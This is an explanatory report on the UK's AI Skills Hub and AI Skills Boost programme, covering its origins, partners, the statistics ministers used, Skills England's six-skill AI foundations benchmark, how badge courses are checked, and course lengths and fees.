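# The UK AI Skills Hub's free courses and the AI foundations badge: what they teach, how they are checked and what the badge shows

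## What the government launched in January 2026

AI Skills Boost is a joint UK government and industry programme that aims to train 10 million workers to use AI by 2030. On 28 January 2026 the government opened the programme's free online courses to every adult in the UK. Technology companies including Google, IBM and Microsoft made the courses. People reach them through the AI Skills Hub, a government-funded website that lists AI training and links to the providers. Fourteen of the courses come with a virtual "AI foundations badge", which learners can show to employers.

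Much of the teaching covers generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request. A prompt is a written instruction to such a tool, for example to shorten an email to three sentences. In the UK government's press release for the launch, *Free AI training for all*, ministers promised modest uses: drafting text, creating content and completing administrative tasks.

### Two separate beginnings

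The website and the training pledge started a week apart in June 2025 and remained largely separate for seven months.

The January 2026 launch followed a pledge made during London Tech Week the previous year. On 9 June 2025, the then Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, announced a partnership with eleven companies to train 7.5 million workers by 2030. The companies were Accenture, Amazon, Barclays, BT, Google, IBM, Intuit, Microsoft, Sage, Salesforce and SAS. According to the UK government's *PM launches national skills drive to unlock opportunities for young people*, they agreed to make free training materials widely available to workers over five years. The training would focus on chatbots and the large language models behind them, with further courses for particular industries such as healthcare and finance. Starmer announced TechFirst at the same time, a £187 million scheme aimed largely at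 school pupils and students, which people have since confused with the partnership.

Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, met the companies that Friday to agree how they would work together. Microsoft had already committed to training a million workers by the end of the year, and IBM planned to use its existing training programme, SkillsBuild, according to the UK government's *Tech giants join government to kick off plans*.

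UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that funds research, had already awarded a contract of about £4.1 million for the Hub, starting on 17 December 2024 (Contracts Finder, 2025). Innovate UK, the part of UKRI that supports business innovation, launched the site with the consultancy PwC on 16 June 2025. At first it served four industries: agriculture and food processing; construction; the creative industries; and transport, logistics and warehousing. In research for UKRI, PwC had found that over 73% of employers in these industries reported skills shortages in areas such as AI systems and AI ethics. PwC's *Innovate UK Launches AI Skills Hub to turbocharge growth in critical industries* (2025) cites cost and the difficulty of finding the right course as bigger barriers to training than employees' resistance, which only 17.3% named.

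So the original Hub was meant to help people find training. techUK's *Innovate UK launches new AI Skills Hub* (2025), a notice from the technology industry's trade association, described it as a digital marketplace, and PwC expected it to open new markets for training providers. This history largely explains why a site now known for free courses also lists many paid ones.

As late as 14 January 2026, Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister, was still describing the two schemes separately. In a written answer about AI training, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he described the partnership with the eleven companies and then said the government had "also" launched the Hub.

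### How the two became one scheme

Two weeks later they were one scheme, at least for learners. Liz Kendall, by then Technology Secretary, presented the expansion in a speech at Bloomberg's London headquarters. The government had revamped the Hub and added a selection of the companies' courses, with the new badge attached. It also raised the target from 7.5 million workers to 10 million, including at least 2 million in small and medium-sized firms.

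The government credited the higher target to new partners, above all the NHS, Britain's biggest employer. Thirteen organisations joined the original eleven. Four are technology or training companies: Cisco, Cognizant, Multiverse and Pax8. The other nine are public bodies or associations: the NHS, the Department for Education, the Department for Work and Pensions, the Local Government Association, the British Chambers of Commerce, the Confederation of British Industry, the Federation of Small Businesses, the Institute of Directors and techUK. These nine mainly offer access to potential learners. The NHS, the chambers of commerce and the Local Government Association, for instance, committed to encouraging staff and members to sign up, according to Capital FM's *Govt offers UK adults free AI training for work*, which carried the BBC's report of the launch.

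The new number had not reached everybody. In its own announcement that day, PwC (2026) still gave the ambition as 7.5 million.

The government's descriptions of the programme's size do not fit together very well. In June 2025 it called 7.5 million about a fifth of the workforce, and in January 2026 it called 10 million nearly a third. If 7.5 million is a fifth, 10 million is a little over a quarter. The government also described the scheme as the biggest targeted training programme since Harold Wilson started the Open University. The basis for this claim, given in a note at the foot of the press release, is that about 2 million people hold Open University degrees, while AI Skills Boost aims to reach 10 million. This compares the number of people who already hold a degree with a target for people taking a course of perhaps twenty minutes.

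### Who does what

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran AI Skills Boost at the launch, but has since lost its functions to other departments. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published on 22 July, moved AI strategy to the Cabinet Office and much of the science and innovation work to the renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, without naming a department to take over AI Skills Boost. The programme survived, and on 1 December 2026 the business department's *Up to 95% discounts offered through partnership to help small businesses* (2026) cited it as one of the schemes on which the department's latest offer to small firms builds.

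Skills England, the government's agency for skills in England, sets the standard for the AI foundations badge in its *AI foundation skills for work benchmark* (2026). The benchmark lists six basic skills, from writing clear instructions to understanding risks, and states that the virtual badge is for anyone who completes a course covering all six. The agency also assessed the chosen courses against the benchmark. Skills England's chair, Smith (2026), suggested in *AI Skills Boost* that people use the badge on social media and in CVs. The benchmark is labelled "Applies to England", although the courses are open to adults across the UK.

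The companies make and host the courses, so a learner who picks one on the Hub takes it on the provider's own site. PwC designed the Hub with Innovate UK and has been the delivery partner for the whole of AI Skills Boost since January 2026.

On the same day, the government announced an expert panel that includes a union leader. The panel advises the new AI and the Future of Work Unit on AI's effects on jobs, but does not oversee the courses.

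### The programme, the catalogue and the badge courses

The AI Skills Hub and AI Skills Boost are different things, and not every course on the site is part of the badge scheme. Reports of the launch often overlook both distinctions.

The AI Skills Boost programme consists of the 10 million target, the partners and all the AI training that counts towards the target, which includes far more than beginners' courses. The UK government's *AI Skills Boost* (2026) explains that the million completed courses DSIT announced at the launch covered everything the eleven companies had delivered since June 2025, including training for their own staff and courses as advanced as machine learning engineering.

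The catalogue is the Hub's full list of courses, which PwC put at over 660 in January 2026. Even the free courses vary widely. FE Week, a newspaper for the further education sector, reported that the site was directing visitors to Amazon's introduction to generative AI and to the Alan Turing Institute's Mathematics of Machine Learning, which goes well beyond everyday tasks such as drafting an email.

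At the launch, only fourteen courses on that list were badge courses. They are free, and Skills England has checked them against the benchmark.

Claims about one of these often don't apply to the others. The badge courses are free and checked by government, but the catalogue as a whole is neither. The 10 million target is for workers trained through the programme, not for badges awarded. FE Week called the Hub an expansion of AI Skills Boost, though the site began as a separate project. OECD's *UK AI Skills Hub* (2026), an entry in the organisation's database of AI policies, treats the website as a national training programme and calls it a "flagship component" of TechFirst. The government said the courses take "as little as under 20 minutes". Computer Weekly's *UK government signs more partners to boost AI skills across the country* left out "as little as" and described courses that people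 can complete in under 20 minutes, though some lessons on the Hub last several hours.

### The government's case for the courses

Ministers argued that British workers lacked confidence with AI and that British businesses were slow to use it. They said that only 21% of workers felt confident using AI at work and that only 1 in 6 businesses were using it as of mid-2025. Both figures are real but were out of date by the launch, and the second is hard to reconcile with other evidence in the same press release.

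The 21% figure comes from *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Fenton, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026), a survey by the polling company Ipsos. Ipsos surveyed a random sample of 1,189 adults, 591 of them in work, between 29 February and 7 March 2024, almost two years before the government presented the result as new research. Only a quarter of the workers called themselves unconfident, while about half (49%) chose neither description. The survey also found that 84% of those in work had done no AI-related training in the previous twelve months. This is arguably a better case for training, but ministers left it out of the press release.

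In the same survey, just over half of workers chose understanding risks and threats as among the most important skills for using AI at work, and similar shares chose keeping information private and judging whether the AI's answers were accurate. Among the wider public, 40% felt confident about communicating with AI systems in daily life, but only 15% felt confident about keeping their information safe. If that pattern still held in 2026, a course that taught little besides prompting would have focused on the skill people already felt most confident in.

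The "1 in 6" figure comes from DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, a telephone survey of 3,500 private businesses, nearly all with at least five employees, carried out between February and May 2025. Of these, 16% were using at least one AI technology and another 5% planned to. Limited skills and expertise were among the most common reasons for holding back, which supports the government's argument. The other leading reason was that firms saw no need for AI, and 51% of all businesses did not think it relevant to them. A free course seems unlikely to change the mind of an employer who sees no use for the technology, though it might if staff came back with ideas. Interviewers spoke to whoever was responsible for technology in each firm, so the survey could not pick up employees who were using AI without telling anyone.

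Official statistics put AI use higher than 1 in 6. *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026), which the Office for National Statistics (ONS) published three weeks before the launch, estimated that about 25% of businesses were using AI in late December 2025, up 15 percentage points since September 2023. The government's press release also used ONS data to say that firms with fewer than ten employees are 45% less likely than large ones to adopt AI, based on rates of 24.3% for the smallest firms and 44.4% for the largest. The overall rate cannot have been 1 in 6 on the same measure, because even the smallest firms were at 24.3%. The government had combined two surveys with different samples and dates. The rise has continued, and The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* (2026) gives a later ONS figure of 35% for businesses with ten or more employees.

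In an October 2025 report, Skills England found that many employers, especially small firms, did not understand what "AI skills" meant or what their staff needed to learn. Smith also presented the benchmark as the solution to this problem, a common description of the basics that employers and trainers could both use.

The press release said that AI could add up to £140 billion a year to output. That figure is the top of a range that starts at £55 billion, and it estimates the effect of AI spreading through the whole economy, regardless of how many people take a course. DSIT began with the OECD's estimates of how much AI might add to yearly productivity growth. In the middle scenario, growth is 0.97 percentage points higher each year, which compounds to 10.1% over ten years. DSIT assumed that about 41% of this gain would have arrived by 2030, because adoption would be 19% then and 47% in 2034.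 That leaves a gain of 4.1% on an economy of £2,840 billion, or £117 billion.

The estimate for AI Skills Boost is much smaller and simpler. An average worker produced about £77,000 of value in 2024. If training raised the output of 10 million such workers by 1%, the gain would be about £7.7 billion a year, which the government rounded to "over £7.5 billion". The result depends on the 1% assumption, which DSIT called cautious, though it described the result as "highly uncertain". DSIT also cited research from the International Monetary Fund that linked AI skills to wages 7.5 to 8% higher within the same occupation. But people who already have those skills may differ from their colleagues in other ways, and their higher wages are weak evidence of what a beginner gains from a short course.

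When the scheme was launched, Roa Powell of the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, said that skills for the age of AI "can't be reduced to short technical courses alone", and that workers also needed help to build judgement and critical thinking. Sharron Gunn, head of BCS, the professional body for IT, welcomed the scheme and the idea of a benchmarked level of skill, but wanted company boards to learn about the technology too, so that workers were not the only ones who had to adapt.

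## The six skills a course must cover, and how courses are checked

Skills England published its benchmark, a short piece of guidance, on the day of the launch. The benchmark groups the six skills a badge course must cover into three "domains" of two skills each.

| Domain | Skill | Skills England's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Writing clear instructions for AI tools | None, beyond better and more accurate answers |
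| Technical | Using AI tools for routine processes and tasks | Drafting messages, organising information |
| Non-technical | Using simple software that automates work tasks | Sending reminders |
| Non-technical | Adjusting how an AI tool works to get better results | Choosing the tone of writing, changing privacy and safety settings |
| Responsible and ethical | Understanding the risks and consequences of using AI | Deciding when to rely on AI |
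| Responsible and ethical | Analysing information using AI tools | Checking answers, spotting errors, recognising patterns and trends |

Skills England explains its choices only briefly. It expects the technical skills to make people more confident with AI, and so more likely to use it at work. The automation skill is for people who cannot write code. The agency's main point about risk is that AI is not always accurate, so people have to decide when to use their own judgement instead.

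The whole benchmark concerns "simple AI tools", which Skills England does not define. The benchmark's examples suggest chatbots or writing assistants rather than tools a specialist would build. The agency wrote the guidance for companies and trainers who design courses, and for workers deciding what to learn. It works well enough as a list of topics for both groups, but it leaves much to the judgement of anyone deciding whether a particular course is good enough.

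### Where the six skills came from

The three domains were used before the benchmark existed, in the AI Skills Framework, which lists skills by domain and job level, from entry-level staff to managers. The framework is one of the tools in *AI skills for the UK workforce*, a report Skills England published in October 2025. Nisreen Ameen of Royal Holloway, University of London, wrote the report with support from a British Academy fellowship.

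Skills England's *Executive summary with introduction and next steps* (2025) gives fuller definitions than the benchmark does. Technical skills are the practical skills people need to operate, monitor and guide AI systems. Non-technical skills let people without technical expertise understand and critically evaluate AI tools. Responsible or ethical skills include assessing bias, ensuring accountability and applying the relevant law.

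Ameen developed the framework from six national workshops, an expert roundtable and desk research. These methods are a reasonable way to find out what employers and trainers think workers need, but they can't show that people who learn those skills go on to use AI better. Skills England cautioned that the workshops were not statistically representative and that some regional views may have been missing. *Report overview* (Ameen, 2025) includes the usual disclaimer that the opinions are the author's own and not necessarily the agency's. Three months later, the agency used the same three domains in its own standard.

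Skills England developed the benchmark from the framework with "industry experts", according to Smith, who did not name them. The companies that make the courses employ many of the people best placed to advise on it, so some of these companies may have helped to write the standard for their own products. That wouldn't necessarily be improper, since companies often help to write technical standards, but without the experts' names outsiders can't tell how independent the benchmark is.

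The benchmark is much narrower than the framework, with one basic level and nothing extra for managers. Ameen's research offers some support for a common standard like this. Technical needs often differ between industries, but the other two types of skill carry over easily. For example, a care worker and a surveyor both need to know how to check an AI's answer. There also seems to be some demand for clearer standards. *What Works for AI Upskilling in the UK* (Ameen, 2026) reports a later survey with 536 responses, in which 35% of employers saw the lack of clear AI skills frameworks as a gap in training.

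### Checking a course against the list

Someone at Skills England checking a course outline against the benchmark would find it easy to go through the headings, because there are only six. It would be much harder to decide what counts as covering one of them.

The benchmark doesn't set a minimum course length or a pass mark, or require a test. Skills England doesn't specify whether learners have to try an AI tool themselves or can watch someone else use one. A two-minute video about automation and an hour of practice could both count as covering the skill. A 20-minute course that gave the six skills equal time would spend a little over three minutes on each.

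"Using AI tools to support routine processes and tasks" and "using simple software that automates work tasks" also sound like nearly the same skill. The examples help a little, since in the first a person asks an AI tool to draft a message, and in the second the software sends reminders by itself. But read literally, the second skill doesn't require AI, so a lesson on setting up a repeating calendar reminder would meet it. Smith's description in the Skills England blog, "automating routine tasks with AI tools", does require AI but makes the second skill harder to distinguish from the first.

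Adjusting an AI tool raises a similar problem. Someone who wants a friendlier email can change a setting or ask for a friendlier email, which also takes the skill of writing clear instructions. Smith combines prompts and settings into one item. His list has four items and the benchmark has six, but he introduced his list as a selection and presumably did not intend it as a rival standard.

The oddest placing is "analysing information", which comes under responsible and ethical skills. Skills England uses this heading for both checking what an AI tool has produced, which clearly belongs with responsible use, and using AI to find patterns and trends, which is ordinary data analysis. A strict checker would look for both, but a lenient one might accept a lesson on summarising a sales spreadsheet, even if it never taught learners to check the summary. Smith describes this skill as using "simple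 AI dashboards to interpret data trends". He leaves out the checking, and the benchmark doesn't mention dashboards, which are screens of charts and figures.

Even the agency's own publications sort the skills differently. Skills England's *Sectoral overview*, another part of the 2025 report, classes interpreting AI output as a non-technical skill. In the 2026 guide, Ameen gives routine tasks as an example of a non-technical skill, and automation with "low-code" software, which needs little programming, as an example of a technical one. The benchmark classes these the other way round. The labels matter little to a learner on a badge course, which must cover all six skills, but the differences would be a nuisance for a training provider trying to match a course to both lists.

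A more serious problem is that "risks and consequences" is vague. Skills England explains only one risk, that AI can be wrong. It mentions privacy as a setting people can adjust, but says nothing about bias, copyright or putting confidential information into a chatbot. These omissions are surprising because the framework's definition of responsible skills includes both bias and the law. A checker has to decide whether a course that only warns about mistakes has done enough, and two careful checkers could disagree.

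The benchmark is also limited to content. Ameen's guide has separate criteria for how training works in practice, such as whether learners practise on realistic tasks, but Skills England published the benchmark more than four months before the guide came out.

### What "newly benchmarked" means

DSIT's *Free AI training for all, as government and industry programme expands* promised every adult "newly benchmarked courses". "Benchmarked" means that Skills England had compared a selection of the companies' courses with its list of six skills. It does not mean that anyone had tested learners before and after a course, or ranked the courses by how well they teach.

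Elsewhere in the press release, the department used the plainer phrase "checked against". Leon Butler, the head of IBM in the UK and Ireland, went further, saying IBM was "delighted to be accredited and aligned with the Skills England Framework". Accreditation usually implies a formal approval process, and the government did not claim to have one.

Official sources give two accounts of how the courses and the benchmark came together. Smith wrote that Skills England assessed the courses chosen for the programme. Skills England's *AI foundation skills for work* (2026), the web page that introduces the benchmark, says that industry partners use it "to create" courses. Both could be true of different courses. But the benchmark and the first badge courses appeared on the same day, so companies can't have designed those courses from the published version. Either they saw a draft, or Skills England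 checked courses they had already made. Smith's comment in the press release that the agency had "worked rapidly with tech companies" fits either explanation.

Smith told MPs on 22 April 2026 that government would never develop the best and latest AI courses, because technology companies would do that themselves (Work and Pensions Committee, *The work of Skills England*, 2026). So the companies supply the teaching and Skills England adds "a level of certification", which he described as "relatively light touch". He wanted people to feel that a course "is doing the right kind of thing" because it contains the agreed "knowledge, skills and behaviours".

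That last phrase comes from apprenticeships, for which Skills England writes standards with employers' help. The benchmark lists six skills but does not list knowledge or behaviours separately. Smith may have been speaking imprecisely, or the agency may have agreed something more detailed with the companies than it has published.

His other evidence helps to explain why he favours a light check. He told the Work and Pensions Committee it was "crazy" that a significant portion of apprenticeship money goes on end-of-course assessment. He also listed badging a technology company's curriculum, faster approvals and shorter units of training as ways to speed up the skills system.

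This is a decent argument. An AI course can go out of date in months, and a long approval process would use up much of that time. A quick check by a government agency is also better than none, and most courses in the catalogue aren't checked. But outsiders have to take the result on trust.

There appears to be no public account of how Skills England assessed the courses. It has not explained whether its staff took each course or only read an outline, how much teaching they expected on each skill, or whether they rejected any courses. It is also unclear what happens when a provider rewrites a course that has already passed. Providers can change online courses at any time, so a check made in January may not hold for the version someone takes in December.

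These gaps matter more as Skills England attaches its name to the awards. They had become "Skills England digital badges" by June 2026, when the agency published the press release *New tools will help employers maximise AI productivity gains*.

### Checks on providers after the launch

The government seems to do little to check a course's quality once it is running. On 20 April 2026, DSIT answered a parliamentary question about how it assessed the performance of outside providers of government-funded AI training. In the reply, available on Parallel Parliament, the minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the government monitors and evaluates all such courses. His examples were university conversion courses in AI and data science, a pilot fund for AI training, and several apprenticeships and Skills Bootcamps.

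Narayan's examples did not include the badge courses, probably because the question was about publicly funded training and, he said, industry partners deliver the AI Skills Boost courses "at no cost to government". He added only that the government "continues to track delivery" of AI Skills Boost. That presumably means counting courses, which can't show whether they are any good.

The Hub does receive public money, and the plans for evaluating it are more ambitious. A week earlier, Baroness Lloyd of Effra had told the House of Lords that part of the £4 million contract pays for research to guide the choice of courses on the site. Her answer, also on Parallel Parliament, describes a plan to judge value for money from usage figures, survey evidence of better skills and job prospects, and measures of productivity. The surveys could eventually provide useful evidence about the teaching. But Lloyd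 did not promise separate results for each course, and without them a weak course could go unnoticed if the average is good.

DSIT has refused to publish a breakdown of completions by company or course, citing "commercial sensitivity", according to Patel (2026), in *AI Skills Hub risks ‘copy and paste of past failure’*. These figures could help checkers decide which courses to examine, although a low completion rate would not prove that a course is badly taught.

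### The expert panel has a different job

The panel of economists, employers and trade unionists mentioned in the launch announcement supports the AI and the Future of Work Unit. It did not approve the courses, though readers of the announcement could easily think it did.

DSIT named five of the panel's members:

- Daniel Susskind, a professor of business at Gresham College
- Diane Coyle, an economist
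- Abigail Gilbert, of the Institute for the Future of Work
- Naomi Weir, of the Confederation of British Industry (CBI)
- Mike Clancy, general secretary of the trade union Prospect

Their job is to offer strategic advice, help the unit to work with outside organisations and support its programme of work.

The confusion probably arises because the same press release announced the unit and the courses, and because both involve "experts". Smith's unnamed "industry experts" helped with the benchmark, while the panel's experts come from business, universities, civil society and the unions. The CBI is connected to both schemes, since it also joined AI Skills Boost as a partner, but Weir described its role there as pointing businesses to resources and helping their leaders learn from each other.

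Clancy's comments in the press release were about jobs. He wanted workers to have a real voice in how AI changes their work, and warned that cutting graduate and junior posts now could lead to shortages of skilled people later. There is no sign that Prospect examined the courses or was asked to. A review by Prospect would have given learners some assurance from a body that doesn't sell AI.

### How the benchmark fits with other standards

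Sue Pember, policy lead at the adult education network HOLEX, raised a different objection in the week of the launch. She told Patel it was "unclear how" the badge courses "align to national digital skills standards", which raised questions about their "consistency, progression and value". Progression is perhaps the most practical of these worries, because if a course doesn't correspond to a recognised level, learners can't easily tell what to take next and a college can't tell what they have already covered. Pember thought the scheme might turn out to be "more of a rebrand than a step change" without clearer links to standards, better design and more support for learners.

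Patel's article also included a statement from Smith that had already appeared in the government's press release. In it, Smith praised the quality of the courses and the idea of the badge but did not explain how either related to existing standards.

Pember did not say which standards she meant. The most useful comparison is with the Essential Digital Skills Framework, which lists what people need to be able to do with digital technology. FutureDotNow, a coalition that works on workforce digital skills, worked with DSIT to review the framework's section on work and produced an "AI-embedded" version with 25 workplace tasks. DSIT, which launched the badge courses, therefore also contributed to a separate description of the AI skills that workers need.

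FutureDotNow's *Embedding AI into the Essential Digital Skills Framework* identifies four AI skills for every worker: knowing what AI is and how it works, giving it clear instructions, evaluating what it produces, and understanding the ethics of using it. The benchmark also includes giving clear instructions, and it covers evaluating AI output under "analysing information". One of its domains has ethics in its name, but the guidance is mostly about accuracy. The six skills don't include knowing how AI works, so a badge course doesn't have to explain it, though it may well do so.

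The 25 tasks are also much more specific. FutureDotNow words each one as something a person "can" do. For instance, workers should be able to use prompts to solve particular problems at work, while treating AI as an addition to human judgement, not a replacement for it. Several other tasks deal with what Skills England leaves under "risks and consequences". Workers should keep sensitive data out of unauthorised AI tools, avoid giving AI systems copyrighted material, recognise AI-generated scams and follow their industry's AI guidelines. Someone checking courses against this list would have firmer grounds for rejecting one that mentioned wrong answers as the only risk.

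But the framework covers far more than AI. Its 25 tasks include opening a password-protected payslip, finding a secure Wi-Fi network and installing software updates. No short course could teach all of that, and the framework has no pass mark either. Skills England's list is the more realistic plan for a first lesson in AI. A table matching the six skills to the relevant tasks would answer much of Pember's objection, but the benchmark does not mention the framework.

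There are other candidates for a national standard, and employers may not know which to follow. The Hub's contract refers to an "AI skills for business framework", which PwC must keep under review while it runs the site. According to UKRI's contract notice, the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI, will eventually take over responsibility for the framework. CBI's *AI Skills Report* calls for a "UK AI Literacy Standard" to give the whole workforce a consistent baseline for responsible use.

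The word "national" is ambiguous here. The benchmark is labelled "Applies to England" because skills policy is largely a matter for the devolved governments elsewhere in the UK, but someone in Glasgow can still earn the badge. When Johanna Baxter, a Scottish MP, asked the agency about working across the border, its deputy chief executive, Gemma Marsh, described a group of the UK's administrations that was only on its second meeting. Smith told the Work and Pensions Committee that Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland all saw the need for alignment, "if not exactly the same models". Neither Marsh nor Smith said whether the other nations recognised the benchmark.

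Skills England has a case for setting out a common description of the basics early. Learning News' *Government-backed AI benchmarks raise new questions for corporate learning* compares AI with office computing in the 1980s and 1990s. People mostly learned to use computers on the job, and attempts to standardise the skills came later. With AI, the government has defined the basics while working habits are still forming, so employers can compare their own training with an outside standard. Employers still have to teach staff which data they may use and who is accountable for the results.

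Moving early means the list may soon be out of date. At the launch, Zahra Bahrololoumi, who runs Salesforce in the UK and Ireland, was already describing a shift from generative AI to "agents", systems that carry out tasks with less human direction. Ameen's guide described the same shift in June. The benchmark refers to "simple AI tools" and does not mention agents. FutureDotNow recommended a review process to keep its framework up to date. Skills England, however, set no date for reviewing the six skills and had not revised them by June 2026.

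## Finding and choosing a course: providers, length and price

At launch, the AI Skills Hub listed fourteen badge courses among several hundred others. Courses that cover all six skills in the benchmark carry a blue AI Skills Boost badge, and looking for it is the easiest way to find a free course that Skills England has checked. But reviewers found the site confusing enough that some visitors may never find the badge.

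### From the home page to the provider's site

The first difficulty in finding a course is the name. Someone might search for "AI Skills Hub", "AI Skills Boost" or just "AI skills", and several government pages compete in Google's results. *AI Skills Hub*, a critique by Content Design London, an agency that writes and organises web pages, adds that the home page uses both "Hub" and "Boost" without making the difference clear. The box that links to the AI Skills Boost page also looks like part of a picture, so people can easily miss it.

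Wade (2026), in *Free AI classes now open to every UK adult*, a guide on the personal finance site thinkmoney, set out the route on launch day:

1. Open the AI Skills Boost page on the Hub.
2. Tap the banner under the video to reach the course catalogue.
3. Pick a course with the badge.
4. Fill in the registration form and confirm an email address.
5. Start the course.

This took Wade less than five minutes. Wade is thinkmoney's editor-in-chief, though, and someone who rarely fills in online forms should allow longer.

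Users may have to register earlier than Wade's list shows. Patel found that visitors had to create an account before they could open the catalogue, and Buckinghamshire Business First, a local business organisation, tells its readers to register to see everything on the Hub.

The sign-up questions could put some people off. One of Content Design London's reviewers noticed that they asked about agriculture, construction, transport and the creative industries, which are the sectors the Hub served in 2025, before the government opened it to everyone. A nurse or a shop worker might wonder whether the site is meant for them, but anyone can use it, and the badge courses have no entry requirements.

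The Hub also lets users create a profile and follow a "tailored learning journey" beyond the foundations training, though they don't need this for the badge. EVinfo's *AI Skills Hub*, a post on a site mostly about electric cars, reports that answering the questions about skills and industry led to suggestions including a £750 masterclass for AI film-makers and a £590 course on AI advertising.

Learners have to leave the Hub to take a course. Kalam complained in *The UK paid £4.1 million for a bookmarks site* that the "Enroll Now" button was tiny, and that anyone who missed it and scrolled to the bottom of the page would find only a comment section. The enrolment link sometimes leads to a second registration form. Founderz, the training company that runs a course with Microsoft, has its own accounts, and IBM requires learners to register with SkillsBuild. A second account can also mean that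 another company receives the learner's details. To issue its own badge, IBM shares the learner's name and email address with Credly, a data processor in the United States, according to IBM's *Getting Started with Artificial Intelligence*.

### Which courses carry the badge

The UK government did not name the fourteen courses in its press release, and early news reports mostly gave a few examples. Five of the launch courses can be identified with reasonable confidence.

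| Course at the launch | Provider | Stated length | Second account needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Fundamentals for Business | Sage | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Introduction to Generative AI | Google | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Digital Skills: Artificial Intelligence | Accenture | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Getting started with AI | IBM | 3 hours, if it is the SkillsBuild course with almost the same name | Yes, with SkillsBuild |
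| Learn AI for Business Success | Microsoft and Founderz | 1 hour 40 minutes or 3 hours | Yes, with Founderz |

The evidence that a course leads to the badge is strongest for the Sage course. According to Sage's guide to AI Skills Boost, it is one of the Hub's recommended foundation courses, and people who complete one of these can earn the badge. Wade named the other four as examples of the free training but did not explicitly say that each had the badge. They very likely do, because Smith named the same four companies (Accenture, Google, IBM and Microsoft) as makers of the courses that Skills England assessed.

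Amazon probably made at least one of the remaining nine, since The Independent's *How to sign up for the UK government’s free AI courses scheme* (2026) includes it among the companies that helped to build the fourteen. Amazon's Introduction to Generative AI, which was free on the Hub in launch week, may be one of them. It has the same title as Google's course, so learners should check the provider's name as well as look for the badge. Salesforce also had free training on the Hub, through its Trailhead site, but a free course does not necessarily come with the badge.

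Users need to complete only one of the fourteen courses to earn the badge, which Smith promised to everybody who completes "a course which meets the benchmark". The Independent also wrote that the Hub invited users "to complete 14 free modules", which makes them sound like parts of a single course.

Carmi, Duarte and colleagues (2026) objected in *The Real Cost of the UK's 'Free AI Training for All'* that all fourteen courses came from big US organisations, which used them to promote their own platforms. They were wrong that all the providers were American, because Sage is British, but their worry about promotion is reasonable. Several instructors on the Microsoft and Founderz course, for instance, lead Microsoft's work on Copilot, its AI assistant. A learner whose employer uses Copilot may well prefer such a course, but someone who hasn't chosen a tool has reason to keep in mind that the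 provider sells one.

The choice of courses has changed since January, though it is hard to say by how much. Sage now has a course called *AI Basics in 30 Days*, which also leads to the AI Skills Boost badge. Sage gives no launch date for it, so it may have replaced *AI Fundamentals for Business* or been added alongside it. In June, IBM (2026) announced a free set of SkillsBuild courses linked to AI Skills Boost, ranging from beginners' lessons to a module for senior leaders and policymakers. IBM did not say whether these courses lead to the badge.

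In December the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade also began to promote free training on a different government website, where it brought together offers for small firms from 17 companies. They include AI coaning from Microsoft, digital skills training from Google, and an Intuit module called "More with AI", which is free at first for 15,000 small businesses. These may suit a business owner better than a general course, but the department did not present them as badge courses.

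### How long a course takes

The published course lengths are mostly consistent. The press release's "as little as under 20 minutes" describes only the shortest course. The Hub's page gave a range of 20 minutes to a day, which Enterprise Nation repeated in its advice to small firms. The Independent and McCann (2026), in *UK Launches Free AI Training to Prepare 10 Million Workers*, reported 20 minutes to nine hours. Nine hours is a long working day, so the two ranges probably describe the same courses.

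Wade wrote that "many" of the classes take under 20 minutes and elsewhere that "some" do, which is the safer claim. The shortest course in the table with a known length takes an hour and 40 minutes.

Founderz gives two lengths for what appears to be the same course with Microsoft. *AI Skills 4 SMBs*, the course page, lists an hour and 40 minutes, but another version of the page lists three hours. Perhaps only one figure includes the optional final exercise, or the company may have shortened the course. The title has also changed, with one version of the page adding "Small" before "Business Success". Content Design London asked, reasonably, what the Hub's time estimates were based on.

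The range in length matters because every badge course has to cover the same six skills. If the time is divided evenly, a nine-hour course spends 90 minutes on each skill and a 20-minute course just over three minutes, though both lead to the same badge.

The courses with known lengths fall in between. On the same assumption, the Microsoft and Founderz course would spend about 17 minutes on each skill in its shorter version and 30 in its longer one. IBM's three-hour course would also spend 30 minutes on each skill. Sage's newer course takes 10 to 15 minutes a day over 30 days, or five to seven and a half hours in total, which comes to 50 to 75 minutes a skill.

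Real courses don't divide their time this evenly, and introductions and quizzes take up some of it, so three minutes per skill is probably a high estimate for a 20-minute course. That is long enough to show learners a vague prompt and a better one, but they would hardly have time to write their own, see the result and try again.

A longer course isn't always better, because some of the extra hours may go on the history of AI or on business strategy, which a person who mainly wants help with emails doesn't need. The Hub's range also doesn't show how much of the time learners would spend practising.

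### Choosing between them

A 20-minute course is a sensible place to start for someone who has never used a chatbot, and they can take a longer one afterwards if they find it useful. It also suits someone who already uses AI at work and only wants the badge for a CV, since the longer courses lead to the same badge.

People who plan to use AI regularly, especially with customers' details or in work where mistakes are serious, should choose a course of at least a few hours, because three minutes on risk is too little for them. They should check the outline for exercises first, since an hour of practice is likely to teach them more than three hours of video.

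The learner's job matters as much as the time available. Sage's 30-day course suits a sole trader or the owner of a small firm, who can fit in a short task each day and handles marketing and invoices. A care assistant would have little use for the lessons on finding sales leads. The Microsoft and Founderz course is also for people running a business, and Founderz describes it as a "leadership program". IBM's course is more general and seems better for an employee who doesn't make decisions about the company's technology.

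An employer who wants a whole team to learn the basics should pick one course for everyone. Sage advises firms to share the sign-up link and treat the training as a common starting point. If a manager only asks staff to get the badge, one person could spend 20 minutes on it and another a full day, and their training would overlap much less than the manager expected.

People who struggle with computers may find that none of the fourteen courses is the right first step. Sue Pember of HOLEX doubted that the Hub would support learners with low skills or little digital confidence, and called it "hard to navigate". The government's Skills for Life campaign has free and subsidised courses in essential digital skills, which would be a better start for someone who finds it hard to register on a website.

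### What is free and what is not

The badge courses are free, but when Patel analysed the catalogue for FE Week at the launch, around 60% of its more than 590 courses had a fee.

The free courses came largely from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which had 137 courses between them and charged for only four. If the hub listed 590 courses in total, about 354 required payment. Other providers therefore had about 453 courses and charged for about 350 of them, or roughly three in four.

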